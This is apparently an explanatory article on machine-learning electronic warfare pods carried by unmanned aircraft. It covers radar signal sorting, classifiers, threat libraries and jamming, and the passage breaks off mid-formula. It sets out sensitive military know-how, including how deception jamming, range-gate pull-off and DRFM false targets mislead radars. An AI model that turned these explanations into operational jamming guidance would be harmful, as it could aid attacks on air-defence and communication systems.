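# Machine-learning electronic warfare pods on unmanned aircraft: signal classification, autonomy and human control

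## What electronic warfare pods do and why unmanned aircraft carry them

An electronic warfare pod is a container that an aircraft carries under a wing or the fuselage. The equipment inside receives radar and radio signals, and in many pods it also transmits signals to jam or deceive an opponent's receivers. Electronic warfare is the military use of radio energy to sense, disrupt or deceive an opponent's radars and radios, and to protect one's own. Some American documents now call it "electromagnetic warfare". According to Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official history, the US Air Force perfected a jamming pod for its fighter-bombers during the Vietnam War. More recently, the US Army has flown a pod on an unmanned aircraft. Laboratories and manufacturers are also applying machine learning to electronic warfare, using software that derives its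 rules from examples instead of having an engineer write them.

### One mission, step by step

An unmanned aircraft may be sent to keep an air-defence radar from tracking the strike aircraft behind it. The radar transmits short pulses of radio energy and times their echoes to work out how far away a target is. The aircraft's pod can pick up the pulses well before the radar can pick up the aircraft, because the echo has to travel back to the radar and the aircraft reflects only a small fraction of the energy that hits it. In open air, the power of the pulse at the pod falls with the square of the distance, while the power of the echo at the radar falls with the fourth power of the distance. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the pulse to a quarter of its power and the echo to a sixteenth. *Electronics Warfare* (1945), the US government's public account of wartime jamming, by the Joint Board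 on Scientific Information Policy, gives the example of a radar with a range of 70 miles whose signal a suitable receiver could pick up from well over 100 miles away.

The pod next locates the radar. A direction finder measures the bearing from which the pulses arrive, and bearings from two well-separated points cross at the transmitter. A single aircraft can take both bearings, one after the other, as it flies along its track. The pod's processor also measures the pulses and matches them to stored descriptions of known radars.

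The pod then transmits on the radar's frequency. Because the echo is so weak, modest power is enough to cover it. The Joint Board compares the radar to a man who shouts at a cliff and listens for the echo, which he cannot hear if a second man is shouting continuously from the cliff. On the radar screens of 1945, the noise looked like moving blades of grass and hid the spike that marked an aircraft. A pod can also deceive a radar, for instance by sending back copies of the radar's own pulses so that the operators see false targets. Each prepared way of jamming or deceiving a receiver is called a technique.

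Military writers divide electronic warfare into three branches. Electronic support covers detecting, locating and identifying signals, and electronic attack covers transmitting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) defines electronic protection as actions that keep the spectrum, the range of usable frequencies, open to one's own forces. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) from the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for the field, gives frequency hopping as an example. Both sides in the example need protection, since the radar's crew may change frequency to escape the noise and the unmanned aircraft must keep its own radio link working. The Association also counts directed-energy weapons that destroy equipment as electronic attack, whereas jamming pods interfere with the receiver without damaging the hardware.

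### Inside the pod

The American ALQ-131, which dates from the 1970s, has the usual parts of an electronic warfare pod. It weighs 600 pounds, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *ALQ-131 ECM Pod*, and protects the aircraft that carries it. FAS's *AN/ALQ-131 Self Protection Jammer Pod* lists antennas, transmitters, a control module, two or three "band modules" that each cover part of the frequency range, and a combined receiver and processor module. This last module identifies signals and divides the transmitting power among them. It also manages "look-through", the short breaks in jamming that let the receiver detect signals the pod's own noise would otherwise drown out.

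Ground crews program the ALQ-131 before take-off for the threats they expect it to meet. In the air, the pilot uses a small control panel to switch the pod on, enable its responses and read its status. The pod then operates automatically or under manual control.

The ALQ-99, which the US Navy has used since 1971, protects other aircraft by jamming the radars and radios of an air-defence network. An EA-18G Growler, the Navy's crewed jamming aircraft, can carry five of the pods. According to the US Navy's *ALQ-99 Tactical Jamming System* (2021), each pod contains a generator driven by a small turbine in the airflow, two transmitters with their antennas, and an exciter, the circuit that produces the signal the transmitters amplify. The exciter takes its commands from the aircraft's own system and from the crew. A pod may therefore be only the transmitting part of a larger system. To use such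 a pod on an unmanned aircraft, engineers have to replace the rest of that system, including the work the crew did.

### Pulses, the threat library and signals that change

The most revealing feature of a pulsed radar is often its pulse repetition interval, the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next. Its inverse, the number of pulses per second, is the pulse repetition frequency. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses per second has an interval of one millisecond. Radio waves travel 300 kilometres in that time, so an echo from a target up to 150 kilometres away returns before the next pulse leaves. At 2,000 pulses per second the limit falls to 75 kilometres, but the radar gets twice as many echoes from each target. Designers therefore tend to give long-range search radars long intervals and tracking radars short ones, and a listener can guess a good deal about a radar's purpose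 from the interval alone. Radio frequency, pulse length and the sweep of the antenna narrow the guess.

A threat library stores such values for each known emitter (any device that transmits radio or radar signals), along with the technique engineers have prepared against it. John Thompson of the manufacturer Northrop Grumman said in Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* that the vast majority of listening systems in service use lookup tables of this kind. Dan Kilfoyle of Raytheon, another manufacturer, described the logic as "If you see this, then do that."

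Such rules work only while the opponent keeps to the pattern. During the Vietnam War, Nalty writes, operators of the Soviet-designed Fan Song radar doubled its pulse repetition frequency 30 to 40 seconds before launching a missile, to sharpen the image of the target. A guidance signal followed no more than four seconds after launch. Warning receivers in American aircraft picked up both, and pilots had time to dive or turn in ways the missile could not follow. The North Vietnamese then began tracking the aircraft with other radars while keeping the Fan Song powered but silent. Once the aircraft were in range, they switched it on at the high rate, so the receivers no longer had the doubling as an early cue.

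Those crews beat a fixed rule by using their existing equipment differently. Software-defined radars, which generate their pulses under program control, make such changes much easier. Thompson argues that an opponent can now alter a radar's waveform, the shape and timing of its signal, without changing the hardware, and that forces can no longer rely on predefined threat databases alone. His company sells the remedy, but it is clear how the problem arises, because a signal outside every stored range matches either no entry or the wrong one. He also expected today's systems to stay effective against many threats.

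The gap is serious because people need time to close it. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare Could Revolutionize How America Wages War With Radio Waves*, an article in The War Zone, describes the usual cycle. Reconnaissance aircraft record an unfamiliar signal, and their crews do an initial analysis on board. Specialists on the ground then analyze the recording in detail, and engineers develop a countermeasure. Changing a pod's library or its techniques is called reprogramming. Aircraft fly with the old entries until the new ones arrive.

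### What machine learning means here

Cognitive electronic warfare aims to shorten that cycle with software that learns to identify unfamiliar signals or to adapt its response. The software is usually a trained model, a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs come close to the known right answers. A classifier is a trained model that assigns each signal to a category, usually with a confidence score, such as 0.9 for one type of radar and 0.1 for another. It estimates how closely a whole pattern resembles the patterns it was trained on, whereas a lookup table is used to check whether a measurement falls inside a stored range.

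Many classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple calculations. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer for each of many examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

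In an early trial for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), researchers built a network to recognise a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter varies its wave to carry information. Paul Tilghman, who managed the agency's programme, told Aviation Today that the network outperformed traditional methods at every signal-to-noise ratio, though he called the sample problems fairly simple. Recognising a hostile radar that nobody has recorded before is much harder than telling AM from FM, and examples are scarce. Chris Rappa of BAE Systems, a contractor on the programme, pointed out that no giant repository of data on unknown radars exists.

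In reinforcement learning, the software tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high one. It doesn't need a list of right answers. For a jammer, the actions could be its jamming techniques, and the reward could rise when the radar stops tracking. The pod has only the radar's transmissions as evidence, so an engineer has to decide what in them counts as a sign that tracking has stopped.

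With either method, training and use are separate steps. Engineers can train the model on the ground, freeze its parameters and load it into the pod, which then runs it in flight. The claim that a pod learns on board, meaning that the parameters change during the flight, is much stronger. Manufacturers and journalists use "machine learning" for both kinds of system.

### Why unmanned aircraft, and what they lack

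Jamming lasts only while the jammer is in place. The Congressional Research Service lists aircraft endurance as a limit on airborne electronic warfare. In 2022 it reported that the US Army planned to buy long-endurance unmanned systems for this work. An unmanned aircraft can circle for longer than a crew on board could stay alert, and its operators on the ground can work in shifts.

Being close to the radar matters even more than having more time. The power that a jammer delivers to a radar falls with the square of the distance between them, so a jammer at 10 kilometres needs one hundredth of the power it would need at 100 kilometres for the same effect, if its antenna and its direction from the radar stay the same. The power that a pod receives from the radar changes with distance in the same way, so listening also improves at close range. According to Thompson, Northrop Grumman had a concept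 for expendable drones that a Growler would release to serve as close-in sensors.

Flying close to an air-defence radar can also get a crew killed. Nalty opens with an American Phantom fighter-bomber that a radar-guided missile shot down west of Hanoi on 24 July 1965, although a reconnaissance aircraft had detected the radar and radioed a warning shortly before. One of the two men on board spent almost eight years as a prisoner, and the other apparently died in the crash. An unmanned aircraft shot down in the same place has no crew on board, though its operator loses the equipment and perhaps the secrets in its pod.

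The first drawback is limited electrical power. Long-endurance aircraft are slow, and the power in an airstream grows with the cube of its speed, so a turbine like the one on the ALQ-99 would yield about an eighth as much power at half the airspeed. The pod then has to draw on the aircraft's generator, which also supplies the flight controls, sensors and radio link. Any of that power not transmitted as radio energy turns into heat, which the pod must shed. Processors for large models increase both the power demand and the heat.

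Unmanned aircraft also lack an electronic warfare officer on board. A Growler carries one in its second seat, who can notice that a signal looks odd and decide to hold off jamming. For an unmanned aircraft, the officer works at a ground station over a radio link, which the opponent will try to jam and the pod's own transmissions can disturb. If the link fails, the pod can stay silent, follow rules set before take-off, or act on a model's output. Much of the interest in autonomous jamming comes from this problem.

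### Unmanned, automatic and learning

"Unmanned", "automatic" and "learning" are separate properties, and an aircraft and its pod can have any of them without the others. An unmanned aircraft has no one on board, but a specialist on the ground may select every technique by hand, in which case the jamming involves no more autonomy than it would in a cockpit. An automatic pod starts and stops by fixed rules, whether or not anyone is on board. A learning pod uses rules derived from data.

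Automatic jamming dates back to at least the 1950s. The U.S. Continental Army Command's *Countermeasures Evaluation of Receiver R-695/ALT-6B* (1959) contains a December 1958 test report on a receiver that ran an airborne jammer by itself. Before take-off, the crew set a band of frequencies and the characteristics of a dangerous signal. In one setting, the receiver ignored radars that sent fewer than 800 pulses per second, which excluded slower-pulsing search radars and left tracking radars. In its scanning mode, it searched the band, stopped at a matching signal, tuned the jammer to within 20 megahertz of it and switched the transmitter on. It stopped jamming briefly at random moments to check for the radar's signal. When the signal had gone, it switched the transmitter off and resumed the search.

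The aircraft was a crewed C-131B transport, and the opponent was the tracking radar of the American Nike Ajax missile. Only two of five flights succeeded. The receiver took between 12 and 120 seconds to bring the jammer into action, and the testers called its reliability a major problem. The jamming disturbed the radar when it tracked automatically but had very little effect once the radar's operators helped to steer it by hand. The report shows that armed forces were testing such a device by 1958, but not that this was the first. According to the report, the device was built because aircraft had become faster and carried more jammers, with less room for an operator.

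That receiver did not use machine learning. Thompson classifies later systems by how far they can depart from their programming. "Agile" systems switch frequency in a predetermined sequence, while "adaptive" systems change their response based on what they sense, within the limits of their software. He reserves "cognitive" for systems that respond to an unknown signal with transmissions beyond their baseline programming. He was describing what such systems would do, not one in service.

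Official accounts can blur the difference between a pod that learns and one that engineers update. In *A pivotal summer for Army airborne electronic warfare*, Young (2023) writes that the Army's Multi-Function Electronic Warfare pod has a modular design that "effectively adapts to changing threats". Modular design lets engineers exchange hardware and software quickly. The pod had by then flown on crewed aircraft and on an engineering version of the unmanned Gray Eagle. The article reports flight hours and soldiers' reactions, but no test in which the pod learned anything.

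## How a pod detects, sorts and identifies signals

A pod's antenna picks up noise, friendly transmissions and the pulses of perhaps dozens of radars at the same time. From this mixture, the receiver and processor have to produce labels, such as the name of a radar and whether it is searching or tracking. They detect each pulse above the noise, measure it, work out which pulses came from the same emitter, and compare each group with the threat library. Machine learning can help with the sorting, and a classifier can supplement or replace the library match. Sorting errors can carry through to identification because, if pulses from two radars end up in one group, the intervals between them won't match either radar.

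### Detecting and measuring a pulse

A receiver produces noise even when nobody is transmitting. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal's power divided by the noise power. Engineers state it in decibels (dB), as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong. At +10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth.

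The simplest detector registers a pulse whenever the power passes a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more noise but misses more weak pulses. In the standard model of receiver noise, a threshold of ten times the average noise power still lets through about 45 of every million samples of pure noise.

The receiver also has to be tuned to the right band. *The Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset* (Gunn, Hosford and colleagues, 2026) simulated two kinds of receiver for Britain's Alan Turing Institute and its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One takes in every frequency up to 18 gigahertz at once for ten seconds. The other steps through the spectrum in 500-megahertz slices, as real receivers often do, and misses whatever a radar sends outside the current slice. Recordings average 958,728 pulses with the all-band receiver and 30,046 with the stepping one. A pod that steps through the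 bands may therefore receive only fragments of a radar's pulse train.

The processor writes a short record for each pulse, called a pulse descriptor word, which usually holds the pulse's time of arrival, frequency, width, amplitude and direction. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, often does this work. *It's a Complex World 'Radar Deinterleaving'*, an undated engineering paper by Wilson, gives an example with 160-bit records. If 50-nanosecond pulses fill 80% of the time, the records alone need a data link of 2.5 gigabits per second.

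Some of these measurements are much better for sorting than others. Direction changes little from one pulse to the next, so *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as a first filter. Frequency is reliable until the radar starts hopping between frequencies. Amplitude rises and falls as the radar's antenna sweeps past, and Wilson leaves it out of the initial sorting. The record doesn't include the pulse repetition interval, because measuring it takes at least two pulses from the same radar.

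### Sorting pulses by counting time differences

Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and another every 700, and the faster radar's first pulse arrives 130 microseconds after the slower one's. The pod records the first nine pulses at 0, 130, 830, 1,000, 1,530, 2,000, 2,230, 2,930 and 3,000 microseconds. The gaps between neighbouring pulses are 130, 700, 170, 530, 470, 230, 700 and 70. The slower radar's gap of 1,000 never appears, because at least one pulse from the faster radar always falls between its consecutive pulses.

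The classic solution is to subtract each pulse's arrival time from every later one and count how often each difference occurs. In 70 milliseconds, the slower radar sends 70 pulses and the faster one sends 100, which makes 14,365 pairs of pulses.

| Difference (microseconds) | Count | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 99 | successive pulses of the faster radar |
| 1,000 | 69 | successive pulses of the slower radar |
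| 1,400 | 98 | twice 700 |
| 2,000 | 68 | twice 1,000 |
| 7,000 | 153 | ten times 700 and seven times 1,000 |
| any one difference between the two radars | at most 10 | chance alignment |

Both intervals stand out because a regular radar repeats its interval with almost every pulse, whereas a given time difference between one radar's pulse and the other's recurs only when their patterns line up again, every 7,000 microseconds. But the highest count in the table is for 7,000, which is neither radar's interval, so the software can't just pick the highest count. It can start with the shortest interval that has a high count, follow a chain of pulses 700 microseconds apart, remove that chain and count again. The remaining 70 pulses then show the interval of 1,000 microseconds.

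The computation needed to count every pair grows quickly, because ten times as many pulses make about a hundred times as many pairs. A faster version counts only the differences between pulses that are close together in the sequence. Qu and colleagues point out that missing pulses badly degrade this version, since each one corrupts the differences around it.

### When the radar varies its intervals

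Modern radars vary the interval between pulses, partly to hinder this kind of analysis. If the faster radar uses a staggered interval, cycling through 650, 700 and 750 microseconds, the 99 counts split into three groups of 33. The software can still find the pattern because almost every pulse is followed by another 2,100 microseconds later, which is the sum of the three intervals.

Random variation in the interval, or jitter, disrupts this method more. Suppose the radar draws each interval at random from between 630 and 770 microseconds. The 99 differences now spread over a range of 140 microseconds, so each 10-microsecond slot holds about seven. That bump might still be visible with only two radars in range, but with thirty more sending at similar rates, chance alone would put about a thousand differences in every slot, far too many for an extra seven to stand out. According to Qu and colleagues,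 such methods usually fail when jitter reaches 10 to 15% of the average interval.

Software can then fall back on the other measurements and group similar pulses, which is called clustering. In Wilson's version, the program measures how far each new pulse lies from the average frequency and width of every existing group. The pulse joins the nearest group if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one. A small embedded computer running this method found about 120 groups in a two-second recording of real radars. The number of radars may differ, because a worn transmitter can produce several groups and two radars of the same model can share one.

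### Sorting with a neural network

A network can learn which combinations of measurements and timings belong together. *Radar Pulse Deinterleaving with Transformer Based Deep Metric Learning* (Gunn, Hosford and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer, a type of network that compares every item in a sequence with every other item. The transformer converts each pulse into a list of numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. Each training example contains a reference pulse, another pulse from the same radar and one from a different radar. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the reference pulse's point is closer to the point from the same radar than to the one from the different radar.

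After training, a separate clustering program groups points that are close together. Because the network doesn't assign pulses to a fixed list of radars, the number of groups can change from one recording to the next. On simulated pulses, the method reached an adjusted mutual information of 0.882, where 1 is a perfect sort and random grouping averages about 0.

Denser signals give much lower scores. In a 2026 preprint, *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, Agnihotri and Kaur tested a similar network on the Turing dataset. Its F1 score was 0.58, compared with 0.44 for a count of time differences. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how pure each group is with the share of a radar's pulses it contains. The network scored 0.83 on easier simulations with five radars, and 0.75 after the researchers removed 30% of the pulses.

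The Turing test used windows of 256 pulses, with an average of nine active radars per window. The network's output formed about 19 groups per window, so it often split one radar's pulses into several groups. Even the score of 0.58 may overstate the network's performance, because the training and test pulses came from different times in the same ten files, and many of the test radars had probably appeared in training.

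Recordings of real radars are scarcer and usually contain only a few emitters. In *Radar Sensor Signal Deinterleaving Through the Use of a Hypergeometrical Divide Algorithm*, Rybak, Dudczyk and Olszewski (2026) clustered 2,016 recorded pulses from three radars, one of which apparently used two modes. Their program found the four expected groups in 12 milliseconds but misplaced a few pulses. They also describe a 2025 Chinese system that sorted more than two million recorded pulses from ten radars in 58 seconds, with a recognition accuracy above 96%. These results show sorting can work on real pulses, but ten radars are far fewer than the 32 in an average all-band recording of the Turing dataset.

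### Modulation, type and individual transmitter

Once the pulses are sorted into groups, the processor can calculate each group's pulse interval and compare the interval, frequency and pulse width with the threat library. If only one entry fits, the signal is identified. If several fit, or none does, a classifier may extract more information from the signal.

A classifier recognises a modulation by finding, for example, that the frequency rises steadily during each pulse. Many radars do this, so even a correct label only narrows the list of possible radars. To identify the type of radar, the software usually has to combine the modulation with the frequency, the interval between pulses and the sweep of the antenna.

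Recognising an individual transmitter, or fingerprinting, means telling apart two radars of the same model by small manufacturing differences in their circuits. Analysts could use this to follow one air-defence battery as it moves. However, the receiver also has imperfections, which mix with the transmitter's. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) explains that the thresholds for rejecting unknown transmitters may become unreliable on a new receiver. One pod's fingerprints may therefore not work in another pod without adjustment.

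### Three kinds of input

The list of pulse records is the classifier input that takes the least computing to process. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second produces 160,000 bits of records per second, at Wilson's figure of 160 bits per record. A small network can process this data, but each record omits most of what happens inside the pulse. If two pulses overlap, a record may also describe a mixture of both.

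Raw samples preserve the shape of the wave. The receiver stores each sample as a pair of numbers, called I and Q, from which software can calculate the signal's strength and phase at that moment. At 50 million samples per second and 16 bits per number, the stream is 1.6 gigabits per second, ten thousand times the data rate of the records in the example above, and it covers only 50 megahertz of spectrum. Software can discard the samples between pulses, but a 10-microsecond pulse still contains 500 pairs of numbers, compared with five measurements in its record.

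Software can try to separate overlapping pulses. *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network trained on three pulse modulations and tested on three others. The researchers sent the test signals through a software-defined radio and a cable, so the signals included the flaws of real hardware but not the reflections that occur in open air.

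Convolutional networks are often used to process raw samples. They slide small filters along the signal and combine the outputs, so their workload grows roughly in proportion to the signal's length. The network in *A Lightweight Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) uses 2.36 million operations for 128 samples and 18.82 million for 1,024, about eight times as many operations for eight times as many samples. For the same increase in length, a transformer that compared every sample with every other would make 64 times as many comparisons. Gunn and colleagues identify this quadratic growth as an obstacle to using most deep-learning methods to sort long pulse trains in real time.

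The third kind of input is an image of the signal called a spectrogram. Software cuts the pulse into short, overlapping stretches and plots the strength of each frequency in each stretch. A pulse with a steadily rising frequency appears as a slanting line, which an image classifier can recognise easily. The image takes extra computation and can be larger than the signal. One published method uses images of 128 by 128 pixels, which have 16,384 values, far more than a pulse of 500 samples.

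*AIMC-Spec* (Cocks, Dreo and colleagues, 2026) compared five networks on spectrograms of 30 pulse modulations. The networks recognised frequency changes more reliably than phase changes, especially in heavy noise. Phase changes leave only small breaks or faint textures in a spectrogram.

All three approaches need labelled examples. *AIMC-Spec* contains 100,000 simulated training pulses for each modulation, 28 gigabytes in total. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* that larger networks need more labelled data, which is seldom available in changing real conditions. Simulation makes up for the shortage and avoids the need for real recordings of foreign radars, which armed forces keep secret.

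### Confidence scores and unknown signals

A classifier first calculates a raw score for each class it knows. The softmax formula then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, n is the number of classes, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three radars give confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, which add up to 1 before rounding. If the engineers require a confidence of at least 0.9, the software rejects this signal as unknown. If they require only 0.8, it identifies the signal as the first radar.

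The formula depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so it can give a high confidence score to an unknown radar that is slightly more like one known type than the others. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 give the same confidence as 4, 2 and 1, even if the lower scores mean that the signal does not closely resemble any of the known radars. Qu and colleagues warn that classifiers built for a fixed list of categories may assign a new signal to the most similar one.

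Researchers call the wider task open-set recognition. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) formally defines it as a task in which software trains on data labelled 1 to K but must also assign a label K+1 to anything outside those classes, with no training examples of that extra class. For individual transmitters, *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) likewise distinguishes identifying a known device from detecting one that matches no known profile.

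One alternative to a confidence threshold measures how far a signal lies from the examples of each class. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) applies this to the radio signals of drones. A network first converts the signal into a point z. For each class, the software has stored the average point μ of the training examples and a matrix Σ that describes their spread in every direction. It calculates

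d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The software measures how far a signal is from each class using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given gap as larger in directions where the class varies little. The limit for each class is the average distance of its own examples plus three standard deviations. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the limit is 3.5. A signal beyond the limit of its nearest class goes into a pool of unknowns, which the software later searches for clusters that might be new types of drone.

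A signal can now be far from every known class, which softmax doesn't allow. But the method still fails if the network places a new transmitter close to a known one, which may happen when it has learned only the features that separate its training classes. Even when the pod correctly detects that a signal matches no stored class, it can't identify the radar and has no tested technique to use against it.

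### How accurate the classifiers are

Most published accuracy figures for modulation classification come from two datasets of communication signals. According to *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026), RadioML 2016.10A has 11 modulations at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to +18 dB, in frames of 128 samples. RadioML 2018.01A has 24 modulations at ratios from −20 to +30 dB, in frames of 1,024 samples. The paper describes both datasets as simulated, although other researchers describe the 2018 signals as over-the-air recordings.

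Most results for pulse modulations come from private datasets. The last three rows of the table give examples, which Cocks and colleagues collected from earlier studies. The first three rows give more recent results on the public RadioML datasets, including one from *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026).

| Source of the result | Dataset | Classes | Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy |
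|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* | RadioML 2016.10A, simulated | 11 | all levels; low levels only | 66.1%; 43.4% |
| *A Lightweight Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Classification* | RadioML 2016.10A, simulated | 11 | all levels; best level | 61.2%; 91.2% |
| *A Lightweight Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Classification* | RadioML 2018.01A, simulated or over the air | 24 | all levels; best level | 62.1%; 97.9% |
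| Tang and colleagues, in Cocks and colleagues | private, pulse modulations | 12 | −10 dB | 95.5% |
| Shen and colleagues, in Cocks and colleagues | private, pulse modulations with reflected signals | 12 | −10 dB | 81% |
| Bhatti and colleagues, in Cocks and colleagues | private, phase-coded pulses | 6 | −16 dB | 93% |

The lightweight network's accuracy falls steeply as noise increases. On the 2018 data, it is right 98% of the time at its best noise level but only 62% on average across all levels, because the dataset includes signals far below the noise. For a pod, accuracy at the distance where it has to recognise the radar matters more than either number.

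The figures for pulses are much better at the same stated noise level, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the classes differ and the definition of the noise level may too. *AIMC-Spec* averages the signal's power over the pulse alone, whereas its earlier version also counted the empty part of the recording. If a pulse fills a quarter of a recording, that choice shifts the stated signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB. The 81% result suggests how much reflections could matter, although it comes from a different network than the 95.5% result and perhaps used different modulations.

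Test signals also tend to resemble the training signals closely. For example, *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) divides each RadioML set into training, validation and test portions within every modulation and noise level. The test therefore measures how well the network handles new examples of familiar conditions, but a pod over hostile territory would also meet conditions that nobody had simulated.

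### What runs on a small processor

Much of this research uses desktop computers or large graphics processors, which a small unmanned aircraft can't easily carry or power. Agnihotri and Kaur's sorting software processed about 15,200 pulses per second on an Apple M-series graphics processor, about a sixth of the average rate of 96,000 in the Turing dataset's all-band recordings. For each window of 256 pulses, the network took 2 milliseconds and the clustering took 14.9 milliseconds, so speeding up the clustering would help more than shrinking the network.

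Classifiers for single signals already fit on low-power chips. *A Heterogeneous Neural Network Accelerator for End-to-End Multitask RF Signal Recognition* (Song, Stratigopoulos and Aboushady, 2026) lists earlier FPGA designs for modulation recognition that draw 0.36 to 10.5 watts. Some of the designs that draw the least power handle only frames of 128 samples, and a transformer design that draws 0.6 watts takes 2 milliseconds per signal. *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (2026) reports that a design for recognising individual transmitters draws 2.15 watts. These figures cover only the recognition hardware, and a pod also has to power its receiver and any transmitter.

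Song and colleagues' design divides the work between an FPGA and an ordinary embedded processor, and processes each frame in 98 microseconds. They report more than 99% average accuracy above 4 dB on RadioML 2018 signals. They store the network's weights in 8 bits to save memory, but keep intermediate results at 16 bits because radio signals vary in strength much more than image pixels do and coarser rounding reduced accuracy. Engineers can switch the chip to another task, such as recognising satellite-navigation jamming, by loading different weights.

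At that speed, the chip could label each pulse from the radar whose pulses are 1,000 microseconds apart before the next one arrived, provided that each pulse fitted in one frame. In the dense Turing recordings, a pulse arrives about every 10 microseconds, so the chip could label only about one in ten. A pod could sort the pulses first and classify only a few from each group, but the classifier would then depend on the sorting.

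Song and colleagues tested their chip on stored datasets. Price, Li and colleagues had earlier put their hardware on a drone, though for the simpler task of recognising jamming against the drone's own Wi-Fi-type link (*Real-time Classification of Jamming Attacks against UAVs*, 2022). They connected a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, to a software-defined radio. After separate software had extracted eight features from the signal, the classifier needed 1.5 milliseconds per sample. It chose correctly among four kinds of jamming and no jamming in 93% of stored samples. The Raspberry Pi was much slower at training the model, which took 972 seconds, compared with 5.4 on a laptop-class processor.

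In the live trial, the software detected every case of jamming and raised no false alarms, but it correctly identified the type in only 69% of samples with broadband noise and 60% of those with jamming that imitated the link's own signal. The jammer was 1.5 metres from the drone, which was idling, and the team left testing during operation for later work.

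## How a pod chooses and transmits a response

After the pod identifies a radar, or fails to, its software has to select a jamming technique, start transmitting and decide when to stop. It may select the technique from the threat library, by calculation or from earlier trials. To improve on a poor choice, the pod has to infer whether the jamming worked without direct feedback from the radar's crew.

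### Noise and deception

In noise jamming, the pod can concentrate its power on the radar's current frequency or spread it over a wide band in case the radar changes frequency. Spreading the noise weakens it at any one frequency. For example, a 100-watt transmitter that covers 500 megahertz puts only 1 watt into the 5 megahertz that a typical receiver might accept. Noise also reveals the jammer's direction, even when it hides the distance.

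Deception feeds false echoes to a receiver that is still working. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) model a false target as a delayed copy of the radar's pulse with a shifted frequency. If the pod sends the copy back 10 microseconds late, the false target appears 1.5 kilometres behind the aircraft. The frequency shift imitates the Doppler shift that a target's motion causes in its echo. At 10 gigahertz, a shift of 1 kilohertz changes the target's apparent speed by 15 metres per second. The pod can hide the real target in a cluster of false ones by sending many copies with different delays.

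A pod can also gradually draw a tracking radar away from the aircraft. Such a radar accepts echoes only during the range gate, a short interval around the expected arrival time. The pod first sends a copy that is stronger than the echo and has almost no extra delay, so the gate centres on the copy. The pod then lengthens the delay little by little, and the gate follows. When the pod stops transmitting, the gate is in the wrong place and the radar has to search again.

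The copy's delay and frequency have to match the same false movement. A target receding at 150 metres per second adds 1 microsecond of delay every second and, at 10 gigahertz, lowers the frequency of its echo by 10 kilohertz. A radar that measures both can reject a copy whose delay grows without the matching frequency shift.

Jamming of radio links can also use noise or deception. In their survey *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe noise that masks a drone's data signal, and deception such as sending false navigation signals or replaying old but valid messages.

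### Digital radio frequency memory

Deception works best when the pod transmits an accurate copy of the radar's pulse. Many radars compare each return with the pulse they sent and add up the energy that matches. For a 20-microsecond pulse that sweeps across 5 megahertz, this processing can strengthen a matching return by a factor of up to 100 relative to noise. It strengthens an exact copy as much as a real echo, so the pod needs far less power than it would to jam the radar with noise.

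Digital radio frequency memory copies the radar's signal. The receiver shifts the signal down to a lower frequency, and a converter measures it hundreds of millions of times per second. The pod stores these samples and reads them out after a chosen delay, changing the signal's frequency or strength as the technique requires. Another converter turns the samples back into a wave, which the circuit shifts up to the radar's frequency and amplifies. The memory can be small, since a 20-microsecond pulse recorded at 500 million pairs of 8-bit numbers per second takes up 20 kilobytes. IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* describes the resulting signals as false range or Doppler returns that mislead the radar's tracking software.

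The pod has to receive a pulse before it can copy it, so a simple replay always puts the false target farther away than the aircraft. To create a closer one, the pod has to send an old copy early, timed to the next pulse. This only works if the radar repeats both its waveform and its pulse interval. But software-defined radars can change waveform with every pulse, as Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) explain in the RAND report *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*. When they do, a copy of the last pulse doesn't match the next one.

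The memory replays what it has stored, according to settings for delay, frequency and strength. None of this equipment needs machine learning, but machine learning can help the software choose those settings.

### The ratio of jamming to echo

Whether noise covers an echo depends on the ratio of their powers at the radar, called the jamming-to-signal ratio. For an aircraft protecting itself, with the radar's beam pointing at it, the standard formula is

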